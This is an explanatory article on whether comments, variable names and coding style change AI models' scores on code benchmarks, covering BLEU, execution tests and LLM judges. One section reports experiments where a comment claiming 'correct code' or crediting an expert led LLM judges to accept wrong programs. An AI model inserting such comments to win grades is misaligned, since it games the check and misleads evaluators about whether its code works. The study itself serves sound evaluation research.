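# Do heavy comments and coding style inflate AI models' scores on code benchmarks?

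## The question and the routes by which style can reach a score

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs. Researchers compare their programming ability using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for scoring each answer. Programs can include comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. *The RealHumanEval* (2024), a study of programmers working with AI assistance, describes code from language models as "often heavily commented". If a model writes more comments than its rivals, or chooses longer names, can it score higher even if its code is no better?

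Take a small Python function that computes an average:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

And the same function again, with notes:

```python
def mean(xs):
    """Return the arithmetic mean of a list of numbers."""
    # Add up the values, count them,
    # and divide the total by the count.
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The line in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a plain-language description at the start of a function, class or file. If it counts as a comment, three of the five lines are comments, so the comment density (the share of the code that is comments) is 60% by lines. Counting by characters or by tokens, the short pieces into which language models split text, would give a different figure. Both versions return 4 for the list 2, 4, 6. Adding the notes was a behavior-preserving edit, and comments, names, layout and length are all surface features,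 which can change without changing what the code does. Which scoring procedures could give the two versions different scores?

### What each kind of score takes in

Comments have no direct effect on a model's score in an execution-scored benchmark, which runs the model's program against tests and counts passes. Each test pairs inputs with expected outputs. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a single generated answer solves. Python ignores lines that begin with a hash sign. It stores the docstring with the function, but the docstring doesn't change the return value, so both versions of `mean` pass or fail together.

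Running code is inconvenient, though, because each language needs its own compiler and set-up, as Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *CodeBLEU*. An easier approach is to compare the text of the answer with a reference solution. The strictest comparison is exact match, which *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) defines as character-by-character identity. If the reference is `mean` without comments, the commented version scores zero unless the evaluators strip comments first.

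BLEU, a metric that came to code from machine translation, gives partial credit for overlapping runs of tokens:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's single tokens that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its adjacent pairs that do, and so on up to runs of four. A repeated token counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 when the answer is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the answer's length and r is the reference's length.

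The bare function has 16 tokens if each word and each punctuation mark counts as one. Put a single comment above the `return` line, `# add the values and divide by count`, and the total is 24. Now suppose the reference has this comment and the model's answer lacks it. All 16 tokens of the answer occur in the reference, so p₁ = 16/16. But the comment sits between the colon and `return`, and runs that straddle the gap no longer match: p₂ = 14/15, p₃ = 12/14, p₄ = 10/13. The bracket comes to 0.886. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 24/16), or 0.607, and BLEU is 53.7 out of 100 for an answer whose code is perfect. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

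| Reference solution | Model's answer | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| With the comment | Same code, same comment | 100 |
| With the comment | Same code, equally long comment in other words | 61.5 |
| Bare | Same code, comment added | 57.0 |
| With the comment | Same code, no comment | 53.7 |
| With the comment | Wrong code (`*` in place of `/`), same comment | 88.4 |
| Bare | Wrong code, no comment | 81.5 |

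BLEU rewards similarity to the reference, not comments in themselves, so a model that comments heavily loses points when the reference has no comments. A matching comment, however, raises a wrong function's score by seven points, putting it far above a correct function without the comment. The function is tiny, which exaggerates the effect. In a function of a hundred lines, one comment would barely change the score, but a comment on every third line would change it noticeably.

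CodeBLEU, which Ren and colleagues proposed as a remedy, averages four parts: ordinary BLEU, a count of matching single tokens in which the language's keywords weigh five times as much as other tokens, a comparison of syntax trees (the grammatical structure of the two programs), and a comparison of data flow (which variable gets its value from which). Microsoft's *calc_code_bleu.py* weights the four equally by default. For the bare answer against the commented reference, the first two parts are 53.7 and 60.7. If the other two ignore comments, they are both 100 and the average is 78.6, so the missing comments lower CodeBLEU by roughly half as much as they lower BLEU.

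Whether the tree comparison ignores comments depends on the implementation. Microsoft's *syntax match* script calls a routine to strip comments and docstrings from both programs before comparing them, but with the language fixed to Java. Java comments start with two slashes and Python comments with a hash sign, so Python comments may well survive and lower the score in this comparison too.

Names have a similar effect. Ren and colleagues give an example in which the answer differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. They say an expert would award it 100. Their text gives it a BLEU score of 75.71 and a CodeBLEU score of 88.04, while the figure's caption gives 68.14 and 83.97. In another of their examples, a function returns the wrong variable, but its BLEU score is still 95.47.

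The remaining kinds of score come from a person or model that reads the answer. An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to grade an answer or to choose between two. A reward model is trained on records of people's preferences to give an answer a numerical score. In human votes, people compare answers, and a statistical procedure turns their choices into ratings of the models. All three kinds of score are based on the full text of the answer, so a comment can affect them directly. It might explain an obscure step and help the reader reach the right verdict, or it might make weak code look carefully written. The scoring procedures don't separate these two effects, and how far the second misleads automated graders has to be tested by experiment.

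Researchers also use human opinion to validate similarity metrics. The case for CodeBLEU is that it agrees better than BLEU with programmers' ratings of code quality. Ten people familiar with Java and C# rated answers from 1 to 5. If they preferred a certain style, a metric that gave higher scores to that style would have looked more accurate.

Some formulas for code quality include a term for comments. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a version of the "maintainability index" that adds 50·sin(√(2.4·CR)) to the standard one, where CR is the comment ratio. A ratio of 0.2 would add about 32 points. Their published results don't show a bonus near that size (for one heavily commenting model, the two versions of the index are 72.62 and 72.72 in Python), so the printed formula may not be the one they used.

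### Three routes, and what counts as a confound

So far, the style has been in the model's answer, such as a comment that the grader takes as input. Style in the answer can affect every kind of score except one based on running tests.

Style can also affect a score through the question. Many benchmark items show the model a program and ask it to do something like predict the output or find a bug. A helpful comment or descriptive function name in that program may let the model answer without following the code, and a misleading one may lead it to a wrong answer. Strict marking does not prevent this, because the style influences the answer itself.

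The last route is the training data. A model trained on heavily commented or uniformly restyled code may write differently, and it may also solve more or fewer problems. If its pass@1 goes up, the model has really changed, but a developer may credit the content of a new dataset for a gain that came from its formatting.

A stylistic confound is a surface feature that affects a score but isn't part of the ability the score is meant to measure. Whether comments are a confound therefore depends on what the judge is told to grade. A judge told to grade readability should reward good comments, but if the judge is told to grade correctness and the commented `mean` scores higher than the uncommented one, the comment is a confound.

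Comments can also raise a score by helping the model solve the task. A language model writes its answer in order, so a comment it has already written becomes part of the context for the code that follows. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed comments by stronger models at the head of weaker models' answers on LiveCodeBench, which scores code by running it. Comments from solutions that passed the tests raised the weaker models' pass@1 by 17.2 points on average, while comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8, so the gain came from what the comments said about the solution. It was a gain in performance rather than an artifact of the scoring, because more programs passed the tests, though one may object that the stronger model deserves the credit.

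### How AI-written code differs from human code

Style can distort a comparison between models, or between models and people, only if their styles differ. They do differ, but only some models write heavily commented code, and only in some languages and under some prompts.

Xu and colleagues give the clearest figures. They gave eleven models 200 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, asked for code only, and collected 32 answers per problem. Their human baseline is accepted contest entries from before 2020. In Python, the human comment rate was 6.5 (the figures appear to be percentages). Claude-3.5-Sonnet reached 20.5 and DeepSeek-R1 18.9, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 1.3 and Google's Gemma-3-27B 0.5. Seven models were above the human figure, one of them by less than a tenth of a point, and four were below. In C and C++, Claude commented more than the human contestants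 and the other ten models commented less. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual rates are out of date. Pan and colleagues also found wide variation among 88 models, of which 10.2% spent under 2% of their output tokens on comments and 45.5% spent over 20%.

The prompt affects how much a model comments its code about as much as the choice of model does. In a separate run, Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to reason in plain text and then give Python code, and its comment rate was 22.1. When the prompt also supplied a correct human solution to revise, the rate fell to 5.8. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 14.7 to 8.2 with the same change. *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset for detecting AI-written code, used prompts that told models to leave comments out, and most of the resulting programs had none. The median human program in that dataset had one comment line.

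Contest entries don't represent human code well, because contestants write in a hurry and nobody maintains the result. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually compared functions from real open-source projects with correct answers from five older models. GPT-4 added more block and inline comments than the human programmers had. The other four, all specialized code models, tended to add fewer than GPT-4, and three of them produced no inline comments at all. In one example, similar to `mean`, a human function splits a version number in a single line, while GPT-4's version has two comments and an extra variable.

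Studies of whole repositories come closer to everyday programming but have trouble establishing who wrote what. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, matched 7,471 likely AI-generated files with earlier human files of similar size from the same projects. The AI files had a higher comment ratio, while most differences in structure were small. This is the best evidence for the popular impression that AI code is heavily commented, but the comment comparison has a flaw. Mao and colleagues found the AI code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", so every AI file had to contain a comment to enter the sample, and the human files did not.

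Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran automatic detectors of AI-generated code and comments on yearly snapshots of eight projects from 2021 to 2025. They did not measure comment density. The flagged comments were mostly explanations or metadata such as license notices. Over 90% had proper punctuation, though only about half were grammatical. But the detectors flagged 82% of the code in one project in 2021, when hardly anyone could have been using AI coding tools on that scale. Ji and colleagues warn against reading the early rates as AI use, and tidy human comments may share the traits of the flagged ones.

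AI assistance also increases the number of comments in the code people produce. In *The RealHumanEval*, programmers with AI autocomplete added an average of 0.85 comments to the code they were given, compared with 0.59 for those with a chat assistant and 0.41 for those with no AI. Programmers may have written some of the extra comments themselves, because they often type a comment to tell the autocomplete what they want.

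Differences in code length make all the densities harder to compare. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), AI-written code in Python, Java and C has roughly half as many lines as human code, so a model that writes as many comments as a person would have about twice as many per line of code.

Findings on names are more consistent in direction, with AI models tending towards longer ones, but the size of the gap varies. Xu and colleagues found that models tend to use longer, descriptive names with underscores between the words (`max_length` where a contestant wrote `ml`), and that most avoid single letters and names ending in digits. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports a smaller gap, with names in AI-written Python functions about as long as human ones or slightly longer. Human habits may be moving the same way. In over 22,000 repositories that accompany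 research papers, the share of Python function names in the underscore style rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025, although some of these naming trends had begun before language models were in wide use. Comment ratios in the same repositories showed no trend.

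## Comments in answers that are graded by running tests

Comments do not directly affect pass@1, but telling a model not to write any may change its code, because its own comments are part of the context it works from. Pan and colleagues used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 1,055 programming-contest problems, to study the comments models write unprompted and the effect of changing them.

### Comment volume and pass rates

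Across 88 models, comment density showed no link with pass@1. Density was counted in tokens and included docstrings. The sample included 74 models from LiveCodeBench's public leaderboard and 14 that the researchers ran themselves. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 81.0% of the problems with a comment density of 0.1%, while a March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 81.5% with a density of 71.4%. Of the 16 models that solved at least 80%, four had densities below 2% and five had densities above 30%.

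Models differ in many ways besides commenting, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether each model comments more on the problems it solves than on those it fails. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when there is no tendency either way. The median correlation across models was −0.05. In 22% of models the correlation was stronger than 0.2 in one direction or the other, and the largest was 0.53.

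Comments may still have an effect despite these weak correlations. If a model comments more when it is struggling, its comments will be concentrated on the problems it is likely to fail, and even useful comments will look useless. There is some evidence that models behave this way. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, of whether it is on course to succeed. They wrote conversations in which a player guesses a hidden rule, and subtracted the model's internal activations just before the text satisfies the rule from those just after. They then shifted the activations along the resulting direction while the model solved 225 LeetCode problems. Shifting them towards confidence gave shorter solutions with fewer comments, while shifting them the other way gave longer solutions with rambling, think-aloud comments.

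The researchers also trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When a prompt asked these copies to use the preferred word in their variable names, they wrote fewer comments, apparently because using the word raised the internal signal. So the number of comments can change for reasons unrelated to the problem. These tests covered only one small model and measured the style of the solutions, not how many passed.

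The content of comments may matter more than their number. Pan and colleagues had a language model label comments written by 13 models according to whether they explain a choice ("Use dynamic programming because subproblems repeat") or describe a step ("Sort the array"). Models with a larger share of explanations tended to have a higher pass@1, with a correlation of 0.61. But the p-value was 0.027, above the threshold of 0.0167 that was needed because the study tested three kinds of comment. With only 13 models, a correlation had to be very strong to meet that threshold, so the question remains open.

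### Comments borrowed from a stronger model

Having weaker models continue from a stronger model's comments tests whether comments have any effect of their own. For each problem, the three stronger models (Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7) wrote 5 to 15 lines of comments followed by code, and the researchers passed on only the comments. In the baseline, the weaker model answered the same prompt unaided, so it was also told to begin with a block of comments. The experiment therefore compares the stronger model's comments with the weaker model's own rather than with no comments.

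All 12 pairings of a stronger and a weaker model improved significantly on problems that the stronger model had solved, by 8.3 to 25.9 points (17.2 on average). The average gain over all problems, including those the stronger model had failed, is 14.0 points.

In one easy problem, for example, someone typing a word may have held down one key for too long, and the task is to count the words they could have meant. For "aabbb" there are four: "aabbb", "abbb", "aabb" and "aab". Without the borrowed comment, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the runs of identical letters, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. The comment stated the right formula, 1 plus the sum of (run length − 1) over all runs, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Given this comment, Qwen3-8B wrote a correct program.

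The controls show which property of the comment was responsible. The table gives pass@1 for the four weaker models on the problems that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had solved. The correct comments came from that model.

| What precedes the code | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3-8B | Seed-Coder-8B | CodeGeeX4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own comments | 71.3 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 26.4 |
| Correct comments | 85.2 | 70.8 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
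| Correct comments, lines shuffled | 76.2 | 67.4 | 53.1 | 45.4 |
| Correct comments with one step corrupted | 74.2 | 48.2 | 41.9 | 28.4 |
| Comments for another problem | 46.6 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 8.5 |
| Random text of the same length | 51.4 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 6.5 |

The row with one corrupted step is the most informative. A language model changed a single step in each comment, for example by naming an algorithm that fails on the problem, and kept the length, tone and most of the wording. On average it edited 2.3 of about ten lines. All four models' scores fell back to roughly their starting levels, so a comment that looks almost identical to a helpful one doesn't help if the method it describes is wrong.

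Random text lowered scores by 17.9 points on average, less than the 20.8 for comments on another problem, presumably because the models tried to follow the coherent comments. Much of the drop came from easy problems, which the weaker model could often have solved without help. Shuffling the lines kept about two thirds of the gain (11.7 of 17.2 points), which suggests the comments work mostly as separate hints and only partly as an ordered argument.

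Pan and colleagues also rewrote the correct comments in different styles for two of the weaker models, Qwen3-8B and Seed-Coder-8B. Rewording them lowered pass@1 by 1.0 point in both models, and adding hesitant phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed it by at most 1.4. Cutting the text to around half its length lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.7 points and raised Seed-Coder-8B's by 3.4. Replacing the specifics with generalities lowered the scores by 7.0 and 5.3 points, respectively. For this kind of score, then, the style of a comment hardly matters as long as the comment keeps its information.

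In another condition, the comments came from a stronger model that had failed the problem, and they made no significant difference to the weaker model in any of the 12 pairings. This is weak evidence that wrong comments are harmless, because the problems were hard and the weaker models solved only about 2% to 11% of them to begin with, so their scores could not drop much. It is also unclear whether good comments would have helped. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this floor effect and base their conclusion instead on the corrupted and wrong-topic comments, which they tested on problems the stronger model had solved.

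Contest problems are short and self-contained, so the experiment was repeated on larger projects using RepoClassBench. In this benchmark, a model writes a whole class inside a real C# or Java repository and passes only if the repository compiles and its tests succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the comments. Across the four weaker models, correct comments turned 41 Java failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. Comments for a different task turned 18 Java failures into passes and 65 passes into failures, and in C# the counts were 4 and 16. The direction matches the contest results, but the samples are small (130 Java tasks and 61 C# tasks), and only one of the 24 comparisons for individual models was significant. The C# results are especially hard to interpret because the baseline pass rates were below 12%.

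### Forbidding comments and asking for more

A comment borrowed from a stronger model may contain knowledge that the weaker model lacks. When comparing models, it matters more whether a model's own comments help it. Pan and colleagues ran 14 models with LiveCodeBench's standard prompt and with nine additions to it, one of which forbade comments. The table shows the eight models that commented most heavily.

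| Model | Comment density, standard prompt | Comment density, comments forbidden | Pass@1, standard prompt | Pass@1, comments forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 58.6% | 7.3% | 53.7 | 39.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 0.1% | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 39.4% | 9.4% | 59.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 37.7% | 26.6% | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3% | 24.6% | 55.9 | 56.3 |
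| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 0.1% | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 16.9% | 0.3% | 44.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 1.4% | 69.1 | 72.5 |

Gemma-4-E4B lost 14.5 points, GPT-5.4-Nano 13.6, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 6.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 6.1. These are the only four models that normally use more than a fifth of their tokens for comments and largely stopped commenting when told to. Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash also comment heavily, but they only partly complied, and their scores did not fall much. The six models missing from the table had comment densities below 14%, and their scores changed by 2 points or less. Fourteen models is a small sample, and this pattern was identified only after the results were in, but it is what one would expect if some models work out their solutions in their comments.

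Gemma-4-E4B's score fell from 53.7 to 39.2 when it couldn't write comments first, because it wrote worse programs. The comments served as intermediate steps in working out the code. Removing them from the finished answers would have left the score at 53.7, since comments don't affect the test results.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, because the prompt told models to leave out "any explanatory text" as well as comments. A model that usually writes a plan in prose before the code would have lost that too.

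When models work through a problem in comments, their scores depend on whether the prompt allows comments. With the standard prompt, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite is 3.4 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, but with comments forbidden it is 6.9 points behind. GPT-5.4-Nano goes from 3.7 points ahead of MiMo-V2-Flash to 10.2 behind. An evaluator might add "code only, no comments" to a prompt to save tokens or make the answers easier to process, without realizing that this handicaps some models and not others. Each ranking is correct for the prompt that produced it.

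Asking a model for more comments sometimes raises its score, but no prompt works for every model. A request for detailed comments before each major block raised GPT-5.4-Nano by 5.8 points and Qwen3-8B by 4.4, but it lowered Gemma-4-E4B by 11.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini by 8.1. A request for an opening block of comments, in the format the stronger models had used for their borrowed comments, raised DeepSeek-V3.2 by 6.2 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B by 13.7. Almost every model wrote more comments when asked, but the comments were not reliably better. Among the four weaker models, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly under any of the prompts, and its 4.4-point gain was about a quarter of the 18.1 points it gained on average from borrowed comments.

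Stronger forms of planning did no better. Pan and colleagues asked Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B to write a structured plan at the top of the code and, in another test, to write the plan in a separate step before any code. The four changes in pass@1 ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none was significant. Describing a solution at greater length doesn't help a model that can't solve the problem, so developers should not expect a higher score on this kind of benchmark just from making a model write more comments.

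### Reasoning placed inside the code

Training models on comments might raise pass rates where prompting for comments can't. *Comments as Natural Logic Pivots* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined such training with a way of generating comments, and raised the pass rates of models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The idea of using comments as an intermediate step between the problem and the program goes back at least to that paper.

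A more recent version separates the reasoning from the comments. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write short passages of reasoning between special tags at any point in a program, even in the middle of a line. The evaluators remove these passages before running the code, so the reasoning can affect the test results only through the code the model writes.

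The untrained model averaged 61.0% on four benchmarks. When prompted to use the tags, it rarely did so, and its average fell to 56.9%. Training on about 5,000 examples made it use them regularly, but its average was still only 60.6%. It reached 70.3% only after reinforcement learning that rewarded it mainly for passing the tests. As with prompting for comments, a model can adopt the outward form of reasoning without solving more problems.

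Most of the improvement came from the reinforcement learning itself. The same kind of training with reasoning only before the code reached 68.4%, so reasoning inside the code added 1.9 points. On the LeetCode problems alone, the full method scored 69.4%, ordinary reinforcement learning 67.3%, and a variant that confined the reasoning to whole lines, much as comments do, 67.2%. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the content of the tagged passages with meaningless padding, the score was 67.6%. With one answer per problem, differences of this size could easily be noise, but they suggest that comments written between lines of code add little for a model that has already learned to reason beforehand.

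### Token limits, code extraction and reasoning mode

Comments might also affect pass rates by accident, most obviously by using up the tokens available for the answer. Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may produce, and a program that is cut off halfway fails its tests. Pan and colleagues set the cap at 4,096. Averaged over the 14 models, the code in an answer was 463 tokens long with the standard prompt and 740 with the request for detailed comments, so most models had plenty of room. MiMo-V2-Flash was the exception. Its average rose to 2,722 tokens, so some of its answers probably hit the cap, but its pass@1 still went up by 5.7 points.

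Smaller caps on answer length leave less room for comments. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests how models learn unfamiliar programming interfaces, limits most models to 2,048 tokens. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B's answers with detailed comments averaged 1,222 tokens of code, and 73% of that was comments. A few longer answers in that style could exceed a 2,048-token cap, and the failures would look like bad programming.

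For models that reason at length before answering, comments are a tiny part of the tokens they generate. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven small open models 32,000 tokens per answer. On the harder benchmarks, some models used the entire allowance on reasoning in more than half of their attempts and never began the program. In 94% of all such failures, the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

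Even very large token caps can lower scores. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of a system that coordinates several calls to a model, Qwen3.8-27B working in a single call reached a 128,000-token cap in 150 of 500 attempts, and 35 attempts produced no code. Raising the cap to 250,000 lifted its pass@1 from 66.8 to 70.0. A few hundred tokens of comments are negligible compared with caps of this size.

A less obvious danger is that mistakes in code extraction can sharply lower a score. Models usually wrap a program in a code fence, a row of three backticks before and after it, and the evaluator's software has to extract the program. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes two fine-tuned versions of a model that had learned to write fences from their training data. Python treats a stray fence as a syntax error. On three sets of HumanEval+ problems, at most 13.1% of one version's programs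 and 2.9% of the other's passed as written. On the remaining nine sets, both versions outscored the original model on average. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests translation between programming languages, found that the choice of extraction method strongly changes measured accuracy, and by different amounts for different models.

Comments could cause such errors in at least two ways. A long docstring may contain an example with its own code fence, which the software can mistake for the end of the program. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of fence errors in model output, found that 41.0% of otherwise well-formed documents with fences nested inside a block displayed wrongly. Comments could also affect which block the software selects when an answer contains several. *NovelAPIBench* takes the longest block marked as Python that parses. If a model gives a heavily commented first draft and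 then a short corrected version, a rule like this may select the draft. Both effects are only possibilities, since the figures concern fences and formats, not the amount of commenting.

The experiments by Pan and colleagues may have the same kind of problem. LiveCodeBench's standard prompt tells models to enclose the program in a code fence, but the request for detailed comments tells them not to use one. If the extraction software relied on the fence, a model that followed the later instruction could have failed even though its program was correct. That might explain part of the drop for Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini under that prompt, although four other models improved significantly. In its tests on HumanEval+, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) records how the software found each program, so formatting failures can be separated from programming failures.

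Reasoning before answering probably matters more than either caps or fences. Twist and colleagues switched reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer immediately. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher with reasoning than without, but on easier benchmarks neither setting was consistently better. The researchers point out that an answer may still contain text resembling reasoning when the separate section is empty, and comments are a natural place for it. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of library versions, found that Claude Sonnet models sometimes put reasoning in the final response even with reasoning switched on, which broke the expected format.

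The 88-model table from Pan and colleagues contains a few pairs of results that fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 59.4% of the problems with a comment density of 24.6%, and in its reasoning mode it solved 68.5% with a density of 15.9%. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4's density fell from 26.8% to 20.6% and its pass@1 rose from 62.4% to 70.4%. OpenAI's o1 commented less at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, but o3-mini's density hardly changed. Reasoning beforehand may serve some of the same purpose as comments, which would hide any benefit of comments in a comparison across models. If so, banning comments would lower scores most when a model can't reason before answering. Running the ban on the same model with reasoning on and off would test that directly.

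## Experiments that change only the comments an automated grader sees

To test whether comments or variable names affect an LLM judge's or reward model's scores, researchers take a finished program, add a comment or rename the variables, and have the grader score both versions. If both versions give the same test results, any consistent difference between their scores must come from the edit. Comparing models that comment heavily with models that don't isn't enough, because their programs differ in other ways too.

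The design works best when it includes both correct and incorrect programs. Suppose a judge grades `mean` and a faulty copy that multiplies where it should divide. A comment that clarifies the code should make the judge more likely to accept the first and reject the second. If the judge accepts both more often, the comment has made it more lenient without helping it tell correct code from incorrect code.

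### Comments that vouch for the code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues used programs submitted to AtCoder, a programming-contest site. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 beginner-level problems, each with one correct program and one that gave wrong answers. They removed the original comments and made six edits, one at a time. Four added comments, one replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings, and one added a function that the program never calls.

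The six judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and two sizes of LLaMA-3.1. Each judge received the task description and the program, but no tests or reference solution. It reasoned step by step and decided whether the program was correct. The table gives GPT-4o's results for Python.

| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Judged pass rate of a model that is right half the time |
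|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 60.8% | 62% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% | 54% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 39% |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% | 66% |
| One unused function added | 77.7% | 67.2% | 55% |

The last column is the average of the other two, which is the judged pass rate of a model that is right half the time. Without any edit, GPT-4o accepts 84.7% of the correct programs and 36.9% of the wrong ones, so the judged pass rate is 60.8%. If every program carries the comment "correct code", GPT-4o accepts 92.2% of the correct programs and 49.0% of the wrong ones, and the judged pass rate is 70.6%.

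That gain of about 10 points corresponds to a larger difference in correctness, because each extra percentage point of correct programs raises this judge's pass rate by only about half a point. To gain 10 points by solving more problems, the model would have to go from solving 50% of them to about 70%.

Other judges were even more susceptible to the comment. In Python, Claude-3.5-Sonnet accepted 64.2% of correct programs without the comment and 82.8% with it, while the share of wrong programs it rejected fell from 80.7% to 65.3%. The larger LLaMA model's acceptance of correct programs rose from 49.0% to 83.3%, and its rejection of wrong ones fell from 83.5% to 58.1%. With the LLaMA judge, the measured pass rate of a model that is right half the time would rise from 33% to 63%.

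Overall accuracy, the usual check on a judge, may not reveal this problem. On an equal mix of right and wrong programs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6% when the comment was present. The larger LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because it had been too strict and the comment made it more lenient. But if only one model in a comparison writes such comments, only that model benefits from the more lenient grading.

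Crediting an expert had much less effect than claiming correctness, but it can still change a verdict. In the conference version of the paper, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a program that should count the primes up to 300. It tries divisors starting from 1 instead of 2, so it finds a divisor for every number and prints 0. The judge rejects the program, but accepts it when a comment attributes the code to an expert. This version also adds two older code-specialized models, CodeLLaMA-7B and CodeLLaMA-34B, and reports that all eight judges were vulnerable.

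### Edits that lower the score

Comments can also lower a score. GPT-4o reacted most strongly to two or three comments that misdescribed the program's task, such as "Make an empty tuple" in a program that computes a greatest common divisor. Its acceptance of correct programs fell by 24.2 points in Python and 26.7 in Java. These programs still solved the problem, which was the criterion Moon and colleagues used, though a human reviewer might also be suspicious of code that doesn't match its comments.

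The false descriptions shifted accuracy more for the larger model in each family. Averaged over correct and wrong programs in all the languages, the shift was 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and 19.1 for the larger LLaMA model and 11.7 for the smaller one. Perhaps the larger models' judgments depend more on what the comments mean, though the experiment doesn't test that.

Comments implying that a beginner wrote the code, such as "I'm new to coding", made judges stricter in 95% of cases, with an average shift of 5.6 points. GPT-4o's overall accuracy in judging Python programs rose from 73.9% to 75.3% as a result, because it had been accepting too many wrong programs.

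The renaming results are harder to interpret. In 80% of cases, judges were more lenient towards programs that used random 24-letter names. In a follow-up with Gemini-2.0-Flash on Python, one-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The letters were random, so the names gave the judge no information about the code. Contest programs often already have very short names, and the judge may favor longer ones.

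Extra length can have a similar effect without any comments. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding eight, which lengthened the programs from about 350 characters to about 1,950, raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's acceptance of correct Python programs from 79.7% to 89.3% and lowered its rejection of wrong ones from 63.5% to 46.7%. Heavy commenting also makes a program longer, so part of any benefit from comments could come from length. Length can't explain the effect of "correct code", which adds only two words.

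### Asking the judge to write tests first

Moon and colleagues tried to make the judge more careful by prompting it to write test cases before giving a verdict. They tested this prompt with Gemini-2.0-Flash on Python. For the model that is right half the time, the comment "correct code" raised the judged pass rate by 10 points under the ordinary prompt and by 7 under the new one.

The new prompt helped more against false descriptions of the task, which now lowered the judged pass rate by 3 points instead of 12. But writing tests in a prompt is a poor substitute for running them, because the new prompt also made the judge less accurate on unedited programs. Its accuracy on these fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and it accepted only 63.8% of the correct ones, down from 79.7%.

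### Ordinary comments and a reward model

The comments in AI-written code mostly explain what the code does, and few models would write "correct code" at the top of a program. Moon and colleagues did not test accurate explanations, but Weon and Kang (2026) did in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*. They mainly study whether evaluators can correct a score by subtracting the influence of style, but their raw scores also measure that influence directly.

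The researchers started from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with tests, and made four versions of each solution: correct and terse, correct and commented, buggy and terse, and buggy and commented. To create a bug, they changed one detail, such as `<` to `<=` or a plus sign to a minus, and kept the result only if it failed the tests. The commented versions have a docstring, comments within the code and a closing comment. The researchers ran every version to confirm that the correct ones passed and the buggy ones failed. This left 353 problems and 1,412 programs.

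In the researchers' first attempt, the tool that inserted the bugs also reformatted the code, while the correct solutions kept their original layout. A classifier given only surface features could therefore partly distinguish buggy programs from correct ones, scoring 0.638 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers fixed this by passing all the programs through the same formatting step.

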